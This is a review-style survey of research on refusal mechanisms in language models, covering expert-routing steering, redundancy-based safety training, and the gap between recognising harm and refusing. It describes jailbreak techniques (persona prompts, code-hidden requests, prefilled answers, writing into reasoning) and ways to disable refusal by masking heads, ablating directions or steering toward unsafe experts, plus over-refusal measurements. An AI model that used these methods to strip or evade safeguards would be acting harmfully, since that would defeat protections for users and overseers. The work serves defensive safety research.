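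| Model | AIM jailbreak | TDC2023 | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7 → 27 | 98 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 12 → 17 | 74 → 77 | 66 → 80 | 82 → 86 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 93 → 97 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The AIM test has 60 prompts, so Qwen3's gain is about 12 more safe responses, and the steered model still answered nearly three-quarters of the prompts unsafely. On ordinary harmful requests, every model except Mixtral, the oldest of the four, had almost no room to improve. Mixtral gained 3, 14 and 4 points. Its 14-point gain on MaliciousInstruct is arguably better evidence for the method than the headline figure, because the test uses plain requests and the steered model refuses most of them. The method can also be used to lower safety, and that effect is larger.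 Steering Mixtral toward the unsafe experts cut its MaliciousInstruct score from 66% to 25%.

Fayyaz and colleagues checked for over-refusal with 100 harmless instructions that contain misleading verbs, such as "How to capture precious moments?" Every model complied with all of them in every setting. This is reassuring, but because even the unsteered models passed perfectly, the test may be too easy to reveal a modest rise in over-refusal. Like the XSTest measurement described earlier, it also relies on matching refusal phrases. Gemma-3-27B rated the fluency of the steered answers, and the scores stayed at 99 or 100%. However, it was told to consider only grammar, word choice and sentence structure and to ignore factual accuracy, so well-formed nonsense could pass.

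### Faithfulness to documents

Steering works more broadly on a different problem. Many systems ask a model to answer from retrieved documents, but the model may instead rely on what it learned in training. For example, given a document saying that Google developed the iPod, unsteered Qwen3 still answered "Apple". After steering, it answered "Google", which is false but faithful to the document.

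To find the relevant experts, Fayyaz and colleagues presented questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with and without their source passages. They counted activations only on the question's tokens, which are identical in both versions. This contrast is cleaner than the one for safety, where the two responses differ in wording as well as harmfulness.

They then tested six models on five faithfulness benchmarks. Scores rose in 25 of the 30 combinations and fell in four. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 both improved on all five benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B's score for detecting contradictions between its documents rose from 74% to 88%. Qwen3's score on MCTest, an ordinary reading test used as a control, stayed at 95%.

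The headline 27-point gain comes from Mixtral, which rose from 47% to 74% on MQuAKE, a test that puts a false statement before a question about it. But when the researchers removed the sentence containing the answer from a document, the steered model correctly replied "unanswerable" only 28% of the time, down from 49%. Its control score also fell, from 95% to 88%. Perhaps the steering made Mixtral more likely to extract an answer from any document, even one that didn't contain it. The intervention was also large for this model, switching off 100 of its 256 experts and forcing on 10 others.

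### MASCing: shifting scores instead of fixing them

SteerMoE moves a chosen expert to the top or bottom of the ranking regardless of the token. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a set amount to the expert's score and lets the router rank the experts as usual. In the four-expert layer above, adding 1 to D's score multiplies its probability, before rescaling, by about 2.7. D rises from 0.05 to 0.14, still below B's 0.30, so A and B run as before. For another token, the router gives A 0.50, B 0.25, C 0.10 and D 0.15. The same addition lifts D to 0.41, which puts it ahead of B, and it supplies 45% of the output. Adding a set amount therefore changes the selection mainly where the router already gave the expert a fairly high score.

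The method has to find the right shift for thousands of experts at once. Searching by running the full model repeatedly would be slow, so te Lintelo and colleagues train a small surrogate model. The surrogate is an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It takes the router scores of every expert in every layer for each token of a prompt and predicts whether the full model's response will show the target behaviour. Training the surrogate takes about five minutes on one graphics processor.

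The surrogate uses scores from before the top-k selection because they show which experts were nearly selected. In a model that runs eight experts per layer, an expert that always ranks ninth never appears in a log of selections, but a small increase in its score would get it selected. A log of expert numbers is easy to keep partly because it omits these scores.

Next, the researchers freeze the surrogate and learn a table S with one number for each expert in each layer. They adjust S by gradient descent to minimise

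(surrogate's prediction error, with the desired behaviour as the target) + λ Σ|S|

The second term penalises large tables and pushes most entries toward zero. Any entry smaller than 0.1 in size becomes exactly zero, and the remaining entries, Ŝ, form the mask. When the finished system runs, each layer's router scores g become

g′ = g + ασŜ

where σ is the usual spread of scores in that layer and α sets the overall strength. The mask acts only while the model processes the prompt. After that, the router works normally. Steering the generated tokens as well brought no further improvement and let more unrelated harmful requests through.

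For their main defence test, te Lintelo and colleagues used multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. They trained the surrogate on single harmful requests that the model had refused and on conversations in which people had eventually jailbroken it. The two groups differ in length and format as well as in outcome, so the surrogate could have learned to recognise long conversations. They tested the defence on a separate benchmark, MultiBreak, and counted it as successful only if every response was coherent and harmless. Across seven models, the average success rate rose from 52.5% without steering to 83.9% with the mask, while SteerMoE, adapted to the same task, reached 58.4%.

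The steered models often stayed on topic. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3 for an article explaining that the health effects of Agent Orange were not a hoax, and then for the opposing view. Without steering, Qwen3 called the health effects a false narrative, but with the mask it wrote that the hoax claim was inaccurate. That response is more useful than the stock refusals that a plain refusal vector tends to produce.

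The mask also worked fairly well against an attacker that had been told about it. In this test, te Lintelo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the attacker, told it that the target used a static routing mask, and let it rephrase whenever the target refused. Three models withstood the attack on 74.3% of harmful objectives with the mask, compared with 30.7% without it.

Control experiments indicate that the choice of experts matters. When the researchers moved the same mask values to randomly chosen experts, Qwen3's success rate was 41.1%, compared with 47.2% unsteered and 89.2% with the real mask. The choice of surrogate also mattered. A simple linear surrogate predicted Qwen3's behaviour with 84.7% accuracy, but the mask derived from it achieved a success rate of only 48.5%. As in the experiments of Yang, Ding and colleagues, predicting behaviour from router scores did not guarantee the ability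 to control it.

The defensive masks made the models refuse 3.3 percentage points more benign prompts on average. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a test of instruction-following fell by 3.8 points. The largest losses were in Mixtral and Phi-3.5, which run only two experts per token, so each substitution replaces half of the layer's expert computation. The figure for benign refusals may be too low, because the prompts were general reasoning questions, which seldom look dangerous, and the researchers had already rejected any setting that raised side effects by more than 5 points on separate tuning data.

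Different masks can give one model different policies without retraining. A mask for political neutrality made four models take no position on 75.4% of political questions, up from 31.8%. Another, which a platform for verified adults might want, made four models write adult content for 82.0% of requests, up from 52.6%.

### Graded against forced selection

te Lintelo and colleagues also built a version of their method that forces the chosen experts to run. Its average defence success was 69.0%, compared with 83.9% for the graded mask and 52.5% without steering. The graded mask did better on all seven models, by 12 to 17 points.

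te Lintelo and colleagues hypothesize that forcing an expert in with an infinite score makes the router give it an extreme weight unrelated to the context, whereas a moderate shift lets the router keep responding to the prompt. Their comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because in the forced version the surrogate also received only which experts ran, without their scores, and the mask could promote experts but not suppress them. Either difference could account for part of the 15-point gap.

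The result is also weaker evidence about SteerMoE than it may seem. Te Lintelo and colleagues describe SteerMoE as using infinite scores, but the rule that Fayyaz and colleagues published puts an activated expert's score only slightly above the previous highest score. In the four-expert example, that rule gave D about half of the output, while an infinite score would have given it practically all.

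Varying α is a cleaner test because it changes only the strength of a mask. On the data used for tuning, Qwen3's defence success fell from 89.2% at α = 1.75 to 23.1% at α = 2. Phi-3.5's success fell to 20.1% at α = 1.5, well below the 57.7% it achieved without steering. Te Lintelo and colleagues attribute these drops to shifts so large that they force experts in or out for almost every token, much as the forced version does. The results support their explanation, but they also mean that an engineer has to tune α separately for each model, and that a setting slightly too high can be worse than no defence.

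Other evidence confirms that an expert's weight matters as well as its selection. Athmaram and colleagues forced an expert associated with religion into Qwen3's selected set at several weights. At a nominal weight of one-eighth, an equal share among eight experts, the probability of religious words hardly changed. At 0.42, about what a top-ranked expert normally receives, it rose to 3.45 times its usual level, while a random expert never raised it above normal. But more weight strengthened the intended effect here, whereas the hypothesis about forced selection holds that too much weight harms it. The task may explain the difference, since raising the probability of a few words is much simpler than sustaining a defence through a long conversation.

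Even a well-tuned mask can only select among the experts a model already has. Te Lintelo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the routing cannot produce safe behaviour if those experts never learned to respond safely, or if someone has poisoned them.

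## The case for training safety into every path

Steering vectors and expert masks both rely on safe behaviour the model has already learned. If that behaviour depends on a few components, an attacker can switch it off about as easily as an engineer can strengthen it. Fayyaz and colleagues, who made Mixtral much less safe by changing which experts ran, called for alignment across all routes through a model. Other researchers want the same for attention heads, neurons and directions. In their view, neither kind of inference-time edit can be relied on for safety until training has spread refusal so widely that no small change can remove it.

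Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that current models fail open. A fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks, like a lock that stays shut during a power cut, while a fail-open system allows it. Removing one refusal direction from Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 2.5% to 92%, and all six jailbreaks they tried weakened the activation of that direction, by as much as 83%. A model may have several refusal directions, as Joad and colleagues found, but they offer little protection if removing one disables the rest, so each has to be able to produce a refusal after the others have failed.

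### Masking the heads that write refusal

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for this weakness in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each harmful prompt, they took the vector o that a head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and measured how far it extends along the refusal direction r:

score = |o · r| / ‖r‖

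They then masked the n highest-scoring heads, let the model answer, and had Llama-Guard-3-8B judge the result.

The absolute value makes this an imperfect ranking. If r = (3, 4), a head that writes (1, 2) and one that writes (−1, −2) both score 2.2, although the first pushes the model toward refusal and the second away from it.

Even so, masking a moderate number of heads substantially raised the rate of harmful answers to 50 test prompts. Llama-3 had refused to give instructions for poisoning someone's food, but it gave them when 50 of its 1,024 heads (about 5%) were masked. In Llama-2, two heads in layer 12 and two in layer 16 ranked near the top for every prompt. Jailbreak prompts also lowered the combined score of the top eight heads. This is only a correlation, and the heads may write less because the model has already failed to recognise the harm.

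Masking is also an imprecise test. With about 200 heads masked, the models' answers became very short or incoherent. Qwen replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant in 4% of responses with 100 heads masked and 46% with 200, and such replies can be mistaken for caution. Huang and colleagues don't report masking the same number of random heads, so their test shows that losing these heads can break refusal, but not how much more these heads matter than others.

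### Making other heads learn to refuse

Their remedy is to ablate heads during training. Whenever the model trains on a harmful request, "attention head-level dropout" switches off each head in every layer with probability one-half and doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the expected total the same. On average, all four prominent heads in Llama-2 are active in only one of these steps in 16, since (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. In the other steps, the model has to refuse with at least one of them missing, so training strengthens other parts of the model that can produce a refusal. After training, every head runs as usual.

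The training data consisted of 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, each paired with the model's own original response. The harmless examples ran without dropout, to preserve ordinary abilities:

loss = 0.2 × (loss on harmful requests, with dropout) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless requests, without dropout)

The table gives percentages before and after this training. The first three columns show how often jailbreaks produced harmful answers. AutoDAN-HGA evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm, SI-GCG optimises a suffix, and the adaptive attack uses random search guided by the model's output probabilities. The over-refusal test used difficult but harmless prompts.

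| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive | MMLU score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 | 69.9 → 70.0 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

The models lost little capability. Across seven benchmarks, the largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on the science questions in ARC. When Huang and colleagues repeated the masking test, harmful answers increased much more gradually than before.

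However, they don't report the same fine-tuning without dropout, so some of the gain may come from the extra practice at refusing. Masking heads also can't show that other heads took over refusal, because it may have moved out of attention altogether. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports such a shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads had the largest effect on refusal after plain fine-tuning, but feed-forward blocks had the largest effect after training on reasoning or preferences.

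### Redundant neurons and directions

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, come closer to isolating the effect of redundancy. They used −a · ∂L/∂a to estimate how much the loss L on a refusal would rise if a feed-forward neuron's activation a fell to zero. They kept only positive values, which avoids the sign problem in the head scores. During training they held the 8,000 top-scoring neurons at zero and randomly dropped 15% of the rest, then restored all the neurons afterwards.

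Before pruning, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 14 of 313 harmful prompts. A standard safety training method and the redundant one both reduced this to 0, so an ordinary safety test would show no difference between them. Under the most aggressive pruning attack, the original model answered 279 prompts, the model with standard training 245, and the redundant one 9. The standard method used its own published settings, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but the gap is very large. The redundant model's GSM8K score also rose, from 73.6% to 80.7%.

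Coalson and Hong train for redundancy among directions. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction whose removal disables refusal, delete it and all the earlier ones from the activations on harmful prompts, and train the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the deletion is

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Removing all ten directions from the finished Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate from 0 to only 1%. With a variant of the method that deleted only the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. Both versions had learned several directions that could cause refusal, but only the full method made refusal independent of them.

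An attacker could look for an eleventh direction. When Coalson and Hong searched the trained model again, difference-in-means found nothing useful, but gradient optimisation found a direction whose removal let attacks succeed 17% of the time, compared with 93% for the original model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains the model to withstand the removal of a single direction, which is computed only once because recomputing it during training proved unstable. In the same test, attacks on a model trained this way succeeded 37.5% of the time.

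Coalson and Hong report that six jailbreaks had an average success rate of 1.6% across five models. But a prompt that reverses the word order of a request succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 21.5% of the time, and Llama-3-8B complied with more than 83% of harmful requests when the attacker wrote the first few words of its answer.

Disturbing a model's activations during training may not be enough to spread refusal across more directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Llama-2-7B trained with adversarial noise in its residual stream. Refusal became more concentrated, though they had expected the noise to disperse it. The top two directions explained about 74% of the variation in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests, up from 54%. With its own refusal direction removed,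 the model refused 17% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the 20% for ordinary Llama-2.

Refusal may become concentrated because refusals in training data tend to open with the same words, as Labunets (2026) points out in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. If they all start with the token that begins "I'm sorry", every example pushes the final activations toward that token's vector. Labunets measures the spread of the first-token targets by their stable rank, which equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 1 if all refusals open alike and 4 if four openings are equally common. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, refusals were harder to remove by deleting a direction when the training openings were more varied. If this holds in larger models, developers could get some redundancy just by varying how the refusals in their training data begin.

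### Repairing experts instead of avoiding them

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that fine-tuning a whole mixture-of-experts model for safety may teach the router to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, without making the unsafe experts any safer. To test this, they recorded how the original OLMoE routed jailbreak prompts and imposed that routing on the fine-tuned model while it processed the same prompts. The share of harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61%. With their own method, RASA, the share stayed at 94–96%.

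RASA starts with pairs of prompts that have the same harmful aim. In each pair, one is a plain request that the model refuses, and the other is a jailbreak version that succeeds. Much as SteerMoE does, RASA ranks experts by how much more often they run on the jailbreaks than on the plain requests. Liang and colleagues then retrain the top-ranked experts, about 10 to 15% in each layer, instead of changing how often they run. They freeze the router and train only these experts, on varied refusals written by another model.

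Next they freeze the experts and train the router. At each layer they average the router's probabilities separately over the plain requests and the jailbreaks, then minimise the mismatch (the KL divergence) between the two averages. They train the router because some unsafe experts remain unrepaired, and a new attack could reach them by another route. Repairs also change the vectors that later routers receive, so harmless requests may drift toward experts trained to refuse. They alternate the two steps for three rounds.

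The researchers trained on three attacks: FlipAttack, which scrambles the request; DeepInception, which nests it in fiction; and Persuasion, which rewords it as an appeal. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate of harmless responses rose from 4–9% to 100% on all three, and its general abilities held steady. But its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5% to 24%, an increase that seems too large to call modest, as they do. Protection also transferred poorly between attacks. After training on Persuasion alone, Qwen3 gave harmless responses to none of the FlipAttack prompts and 6% of the DeepInception ones.

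Their ablations separate the effects of the method's parts. These are the results, in percent, for OLMoE trained and tested on DeepInception, calculated from the reported differences.

| What they trained | Harmless responses | GSM8K score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 10 | 62 | 17 |
| Selected experts and router, alternating (RASA) | 100 | 64 | 12 |
| Selected experts only | 90 | 72 | 14 |
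| Router only | 8 | 63 | 10 |
| Selected experts and router, together | 92 | 64 | 20 |
| Random experts in place of the selected ones | 100 | 54 | 84 |
| All parameters | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Training the experts provided nearly all of the protection, and training the router alone provided none. Training random experts blocked the attack just as well as training the selected ones, but the model then refused most harmless prompts, so choosing experts carefully mainly helps by reducing these refusals. Training every parameter produced a model that refused every harmless test prompt and could barely do school mathematics. These failures make it a weak baseline and show the risk of training refusal indiscriminately.

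The evidence for the router step is mixed. Liang and colleagues say that leaving it out weakens protection against other attacks, yet Qwen3 trained on FlipAttack did 40 points better against DeepInception without the step. In their favour, an attack designed to steer around the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time against RASA, compared with 60% against full fine-tuning. But they don't report testing that attack on a model with repaired experts and an untrained router, so the result doesn't show how much the router step contributes.

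Another of their tests shows that RASA repaired the right experts, but that safety still depended on a small group of them. Returning those experts to their original weights cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, whereas doing the same to an equal number of random experts left 92%. RASA makes the routes that known jailbreaks use safer, but it provides no backup if the repaired experts fail. It also can't reach refusal signals outside the expert layers, which *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) finds matter more when the prompt includes safety instructions.

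### What spreading safety costs

The computing requirements are small for anyone who can already fine-tune the model. Coalson and Hong's method needs about twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning per update. A RASA training round on OLMoE takes about four minutes on four H100 processors, after 20 minutes to find the experts. But engineers cannot turn down trained-in refusal for one user, as they can with a steering vector.

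Over-refusal is a more serious objection. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, plain fine-tuning gave Gemma-2-9B a uniform, redundant refusal mechanism in which all the components tested had similar effects. The model refused 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts and still let through 44% of jailbreaks. Training on reasoning produced a more uneven mechanism, and the model had 0.8% over-refusal and let through 39% of jailbreaks. So redundancy did not guarantee safety here, and it may have made the model too quick to refuse.

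The newer methods don't always increase over-refusal. Huang and colleagues found almost no change. In Coalson and Hong's tests, Llama-3-8B went from answering 98% of harmless XSTest prompts to 92%, and Qwen2.5-14B rose from 94% to 96%, but Gemma-2-9B fell from 100% to 76%. The test used only 50 prompts, so the small changes could easily be chance, but the drop for Gemma is probably real.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* concludes that none of its three training methods made refusal distributed while also preserving general capability and keeping refusal correctable with small edits. It did not test methods designed for redundancy, so this may not be a general limit. Still, distributing refusal plausibly makes it harder to correct, because a mechanism that survives the loss of any few components should also be hard to adjust by editing only a few.

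It is also harder to inspect. Coalson and Hong found that the last five of the ten directions in their Llama-3-8B were almost inactive on every kind of prompt. They suspect the model had learned a non-linear way to refuse that their search could not detect. An engineer who monitored that model through a refusal direction, as Kwon and colleagues' trigger does, could miss part of what makes it refuse, and might get no warning if that part stopped working.

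## Does recognising a harmful request lead to refusing it?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to represent it as harmful and then act on that representation. The case for pathway interventions rests largely on failures at the second step, and experiments since 2025 show that this step often fails. They also show that some jailbreaks keep the model from representing the harm at all. Both failures look the same in refusal rates, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that they need different remedies. A model that misses the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that represents the harm without acting on it needs a repair to the second step.

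Researchers often say that a model "recognises" harm when its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This doesn't imply awareness, or even that the rest of the model uses the information.

### Reading, steering and removal

Researchers test a direction by checking whether a probe can read the property from it, whether adding it produces the behaviour, and whether removing it stops the behaviour. A direction can pass one of these tests and fail the others, as a toy model adapted from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. Let y be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let the activation be h = (y, y, 0). A later component triggers a refusal whenever the second and third entries add up to more than 0.5.

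| Direction | Does it predict harm? | Does adding 1 cause refusal of a harmless request? | Does removing it stop refusal of a harmful one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | Yes | No | No |
| Second entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third entry | No | Yes | No |

This model normally uses only the second entry to decide. A probe can classify requests perfectly from the first entry, but nothing later in the model depends on that entry. Changing the third entry steers the model, even though it carries no information about the request.

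*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it as evidence of whether it is necessary. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that steering may bypass the computation that would normally produce a feature, and that another feature may compensate for a removed one when the inputs change.

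Removal can also mislead because it may leave the information in place. In the toy model, a researcher who deleted the first entry and saw no change might conclude that the model doesn't use harmfulness, even though it uses the copy in the second entry. Jiang found this problem in small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

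The same gap appears in a larger language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely and examined a probe for truth. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found only about 12% overlap between the features the probe weighted most and those that most affected the model's answer. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Removing these shared features still didn't make the model honest, because it mostly changed "True" to "False" regardless of the facts. *Centered Ablation* (2026) compared directions and found that the one that best separated the two classes was the least effective to remove.

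### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passes the steering and removal tests, but they left open whether it represents refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that the chat template adds.

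When the model wrongly answered harmful requests, their activations at the end of the instruction were close to those of other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they were closer to those of requests the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt reflect whether the model will refuse it. In Llama-2, directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

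Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish them. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This result alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since "No" is both the correct answer and a word that often begins a refusal. A request about making a bomb is a better test because the correct answer is "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". This suggests that the refusal direction promotes the wording of refusal without any judgement of danger. In the discussion under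 *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post about the work, the researchers accept that the direction may elicit refusal words more than a real decision to decline.

Another researcher, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), had mixed success repeating the harmfulness result. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial 23% effect disappeared in a stricter test that used vectors of matched size and a random direction for comparison.

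The separation matters for security because training a model to comply doesn't necessarily erase its representation of harm. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. Their Latent Guard, which uses this signal, correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically as a safety filter. Latent Guard performed less well in Kwon and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that a signal that survives fine-tuning can still fail on unfamiliar prompts.

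In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak. DAN, which assigns the model an unrestricted persona, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, suppressed both. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal direction, and the model still complied. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction alone determines the response.

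They also found that the harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. But they computed this later direction by contrasting harmful answers with benign ones, so it may reflect only that the text so far is harmful. The signal passes the reading test, but this measurement doesn't show that the model could use it to stop.

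Harm recognition also depends on other components to trigger refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that after the attention heads that carry refusal were disabled, even a very large boost to the recognition direction did not restore refusal.

### How much moral information refusal uses

Besides representing whether a request is harmful, models can often judge whether an action is right or wrong, and one might expect the decision to refuse to draw on the same information. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly.

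Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching, which copies some or all of the model's activation on one request into its run on the other. He first copied the full activation and measured how far this moved the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement. He then copied only the part along the strongest 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions representing moral content. The table shows what share of the full effect each partial copy reproduced.

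| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping more directions had a growing effect on the model's moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off. Swapping one direction chosen to represent harm reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, at least as much as swapping all 16 moral directions. So in this model, a richer representation of right and wrong would probably have little effect on refusal unless it also strengthened the narrow harm signal.

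The evidence has some weaknesses. The confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, so the gap could be zero. The experiment also measured internal signals instead of written refusals, and OLMo-3 refuses only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent.

Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so refusal depended on broad moral content. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas the same edit barely affected OLMo-3's. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals depended on more than the single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to determine how much more.

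For GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering, the evidence that recognising harm leads to refusal is only correlational. But Reblitz-Richardson could change the model's decision by writing the start of its reasoning. When the reasoning began with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. When it began with an argument that a harmful request was acceptable, the model complied in six of ten. The link between recognition and refusal can therefore depend on the reasoning in between, so an attacker who can write into that reasoning has a way to break the link.

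### Same topic, different answers

Political censorship offers another way to study the link between recognition and refusal, because models that identify a topic equally well may have learned to respond to it differently. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied nine open models from five developers. Its probes had to distinguish 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown, from 24 matched controls.

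Every probe scored 100% on the prompts it was trained on. This means very little, because Frank also got 100% when separating food prompts from technology prompts, and even after shuffling the labels at random. With 48 examples and about 4,000 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups. A better test is to train the probe on five political topics and try it on a sixth. The real labels still gave high scores, while shuffled labels gave about 50% in a version of the test that held out random prompts. The table compares the real-label scores with human reviewers' judgments of how four of the models answered political questions in Chinese. Reviewers could place an answer in more than one category.

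| Model | Probe accuracy on unseen topics | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini had the same probe accuracy but gave very different answers. The probe scores are somewhat inflated because they come from each model's best layer. GLM-4 averaged only 78.8% across its middle and later layers. The models may also differ in what they know about the events, a problem that a comparison within one model avoids. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 political questions accurately in English but refused some questions on the same topics in Chinese.

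Frank calls the learned step between detecting a topic and choosing a response "routing", which is unrelated to the router in a mixture-of-experts model. Frank inferred this step from the effects of editing directions in the activations and did not locate it in any component. Because these edits were content interventions, the finding that detection doesn't determine the response does not directly support changing which components run.

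The interventions are also less conclusive than Frank suggests. He reports that removing the political direction ended censorship and produced accurate answers in three of four models. The formula was

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

where v has length one. With α = 1 this removes the direction, but in Qwen3-8B most refusals persisted at α = 2 and disappeared only at α = 8. At that strength, the component along v becomes −7 times its original value, so the edit is strong steering in the opposite direction and can't show that the original component was necessary. In the other three models combined, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but began to invent history. It named the wrong event in 39% of its answers, for instance replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and only 1% were accurate. The edit had apparently damaged factual knowledge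 along with the censorship.

Counting refusals would also miss much of this behaviour, because a model can stop refusing without becoming more candid. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of the Chinese political questions. The newer Qwen3.5-4B refused none, but its answers got the maximum score for following the government's narrative. An AI judge gave those scores, though, and in a related check AI judges reported evasion two to three times as often as a human did.

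### Medical hazards and cheating

The gap between information and action also appears outside refusal. *Interpretability without actionability*, the medical study in which a probe identified hazards that the model's answers missed, also tried four ways of correcting those answers. One used Steerling-8B, a model built around named medical concepts that engineers can adjust, and the other three used Qwen2.5-7B. These are the results for hazardous cases.

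| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set hazard concepts to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to zero (Steerling, control) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Set 20 hazard-related autoencoder features to the level seen in detected cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Add a correction vector at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Add a correction vector at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

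Adjusting the hazard concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. The autoencoder had 3,695 features associated with hazards, but adjusting the top 20 changed no answers. The two correction vectors did help. Both are the average difference between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed, computed at adjacent layers. The better one still left 76% of the misses uncorrected. The table omits benign cases, so it doesn't show how many false alarms these vectors caused.

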